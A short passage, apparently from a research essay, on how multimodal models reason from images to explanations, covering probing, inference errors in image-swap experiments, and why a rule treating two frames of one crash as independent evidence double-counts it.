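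These experiments are even further from testing how models explain events. "Blue" is a property of the picture, so researchers can probe a model for it. "The traffic lights had failed" may not be visible in any frame, and a model can register every frame correctly, weigh its expectations sensibly and still not think of this explanation. Bad inference is therefore a serious possible cause of error, though it hardly arises when the question is about a colour. One form of it appeared in the image-swap experiments, where models kept using their old observations and removing the earlier reasoning helped.

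Barua's rule would also need changes before it could describe such cases. It adds the evidence from the image to the evidence from the passage because it treats the two as independent. Two frames of the same crash are not independent, so if both show the same damaged cars, adding their evidence would count the damage twice and make the usual explanation look better supported than it is.
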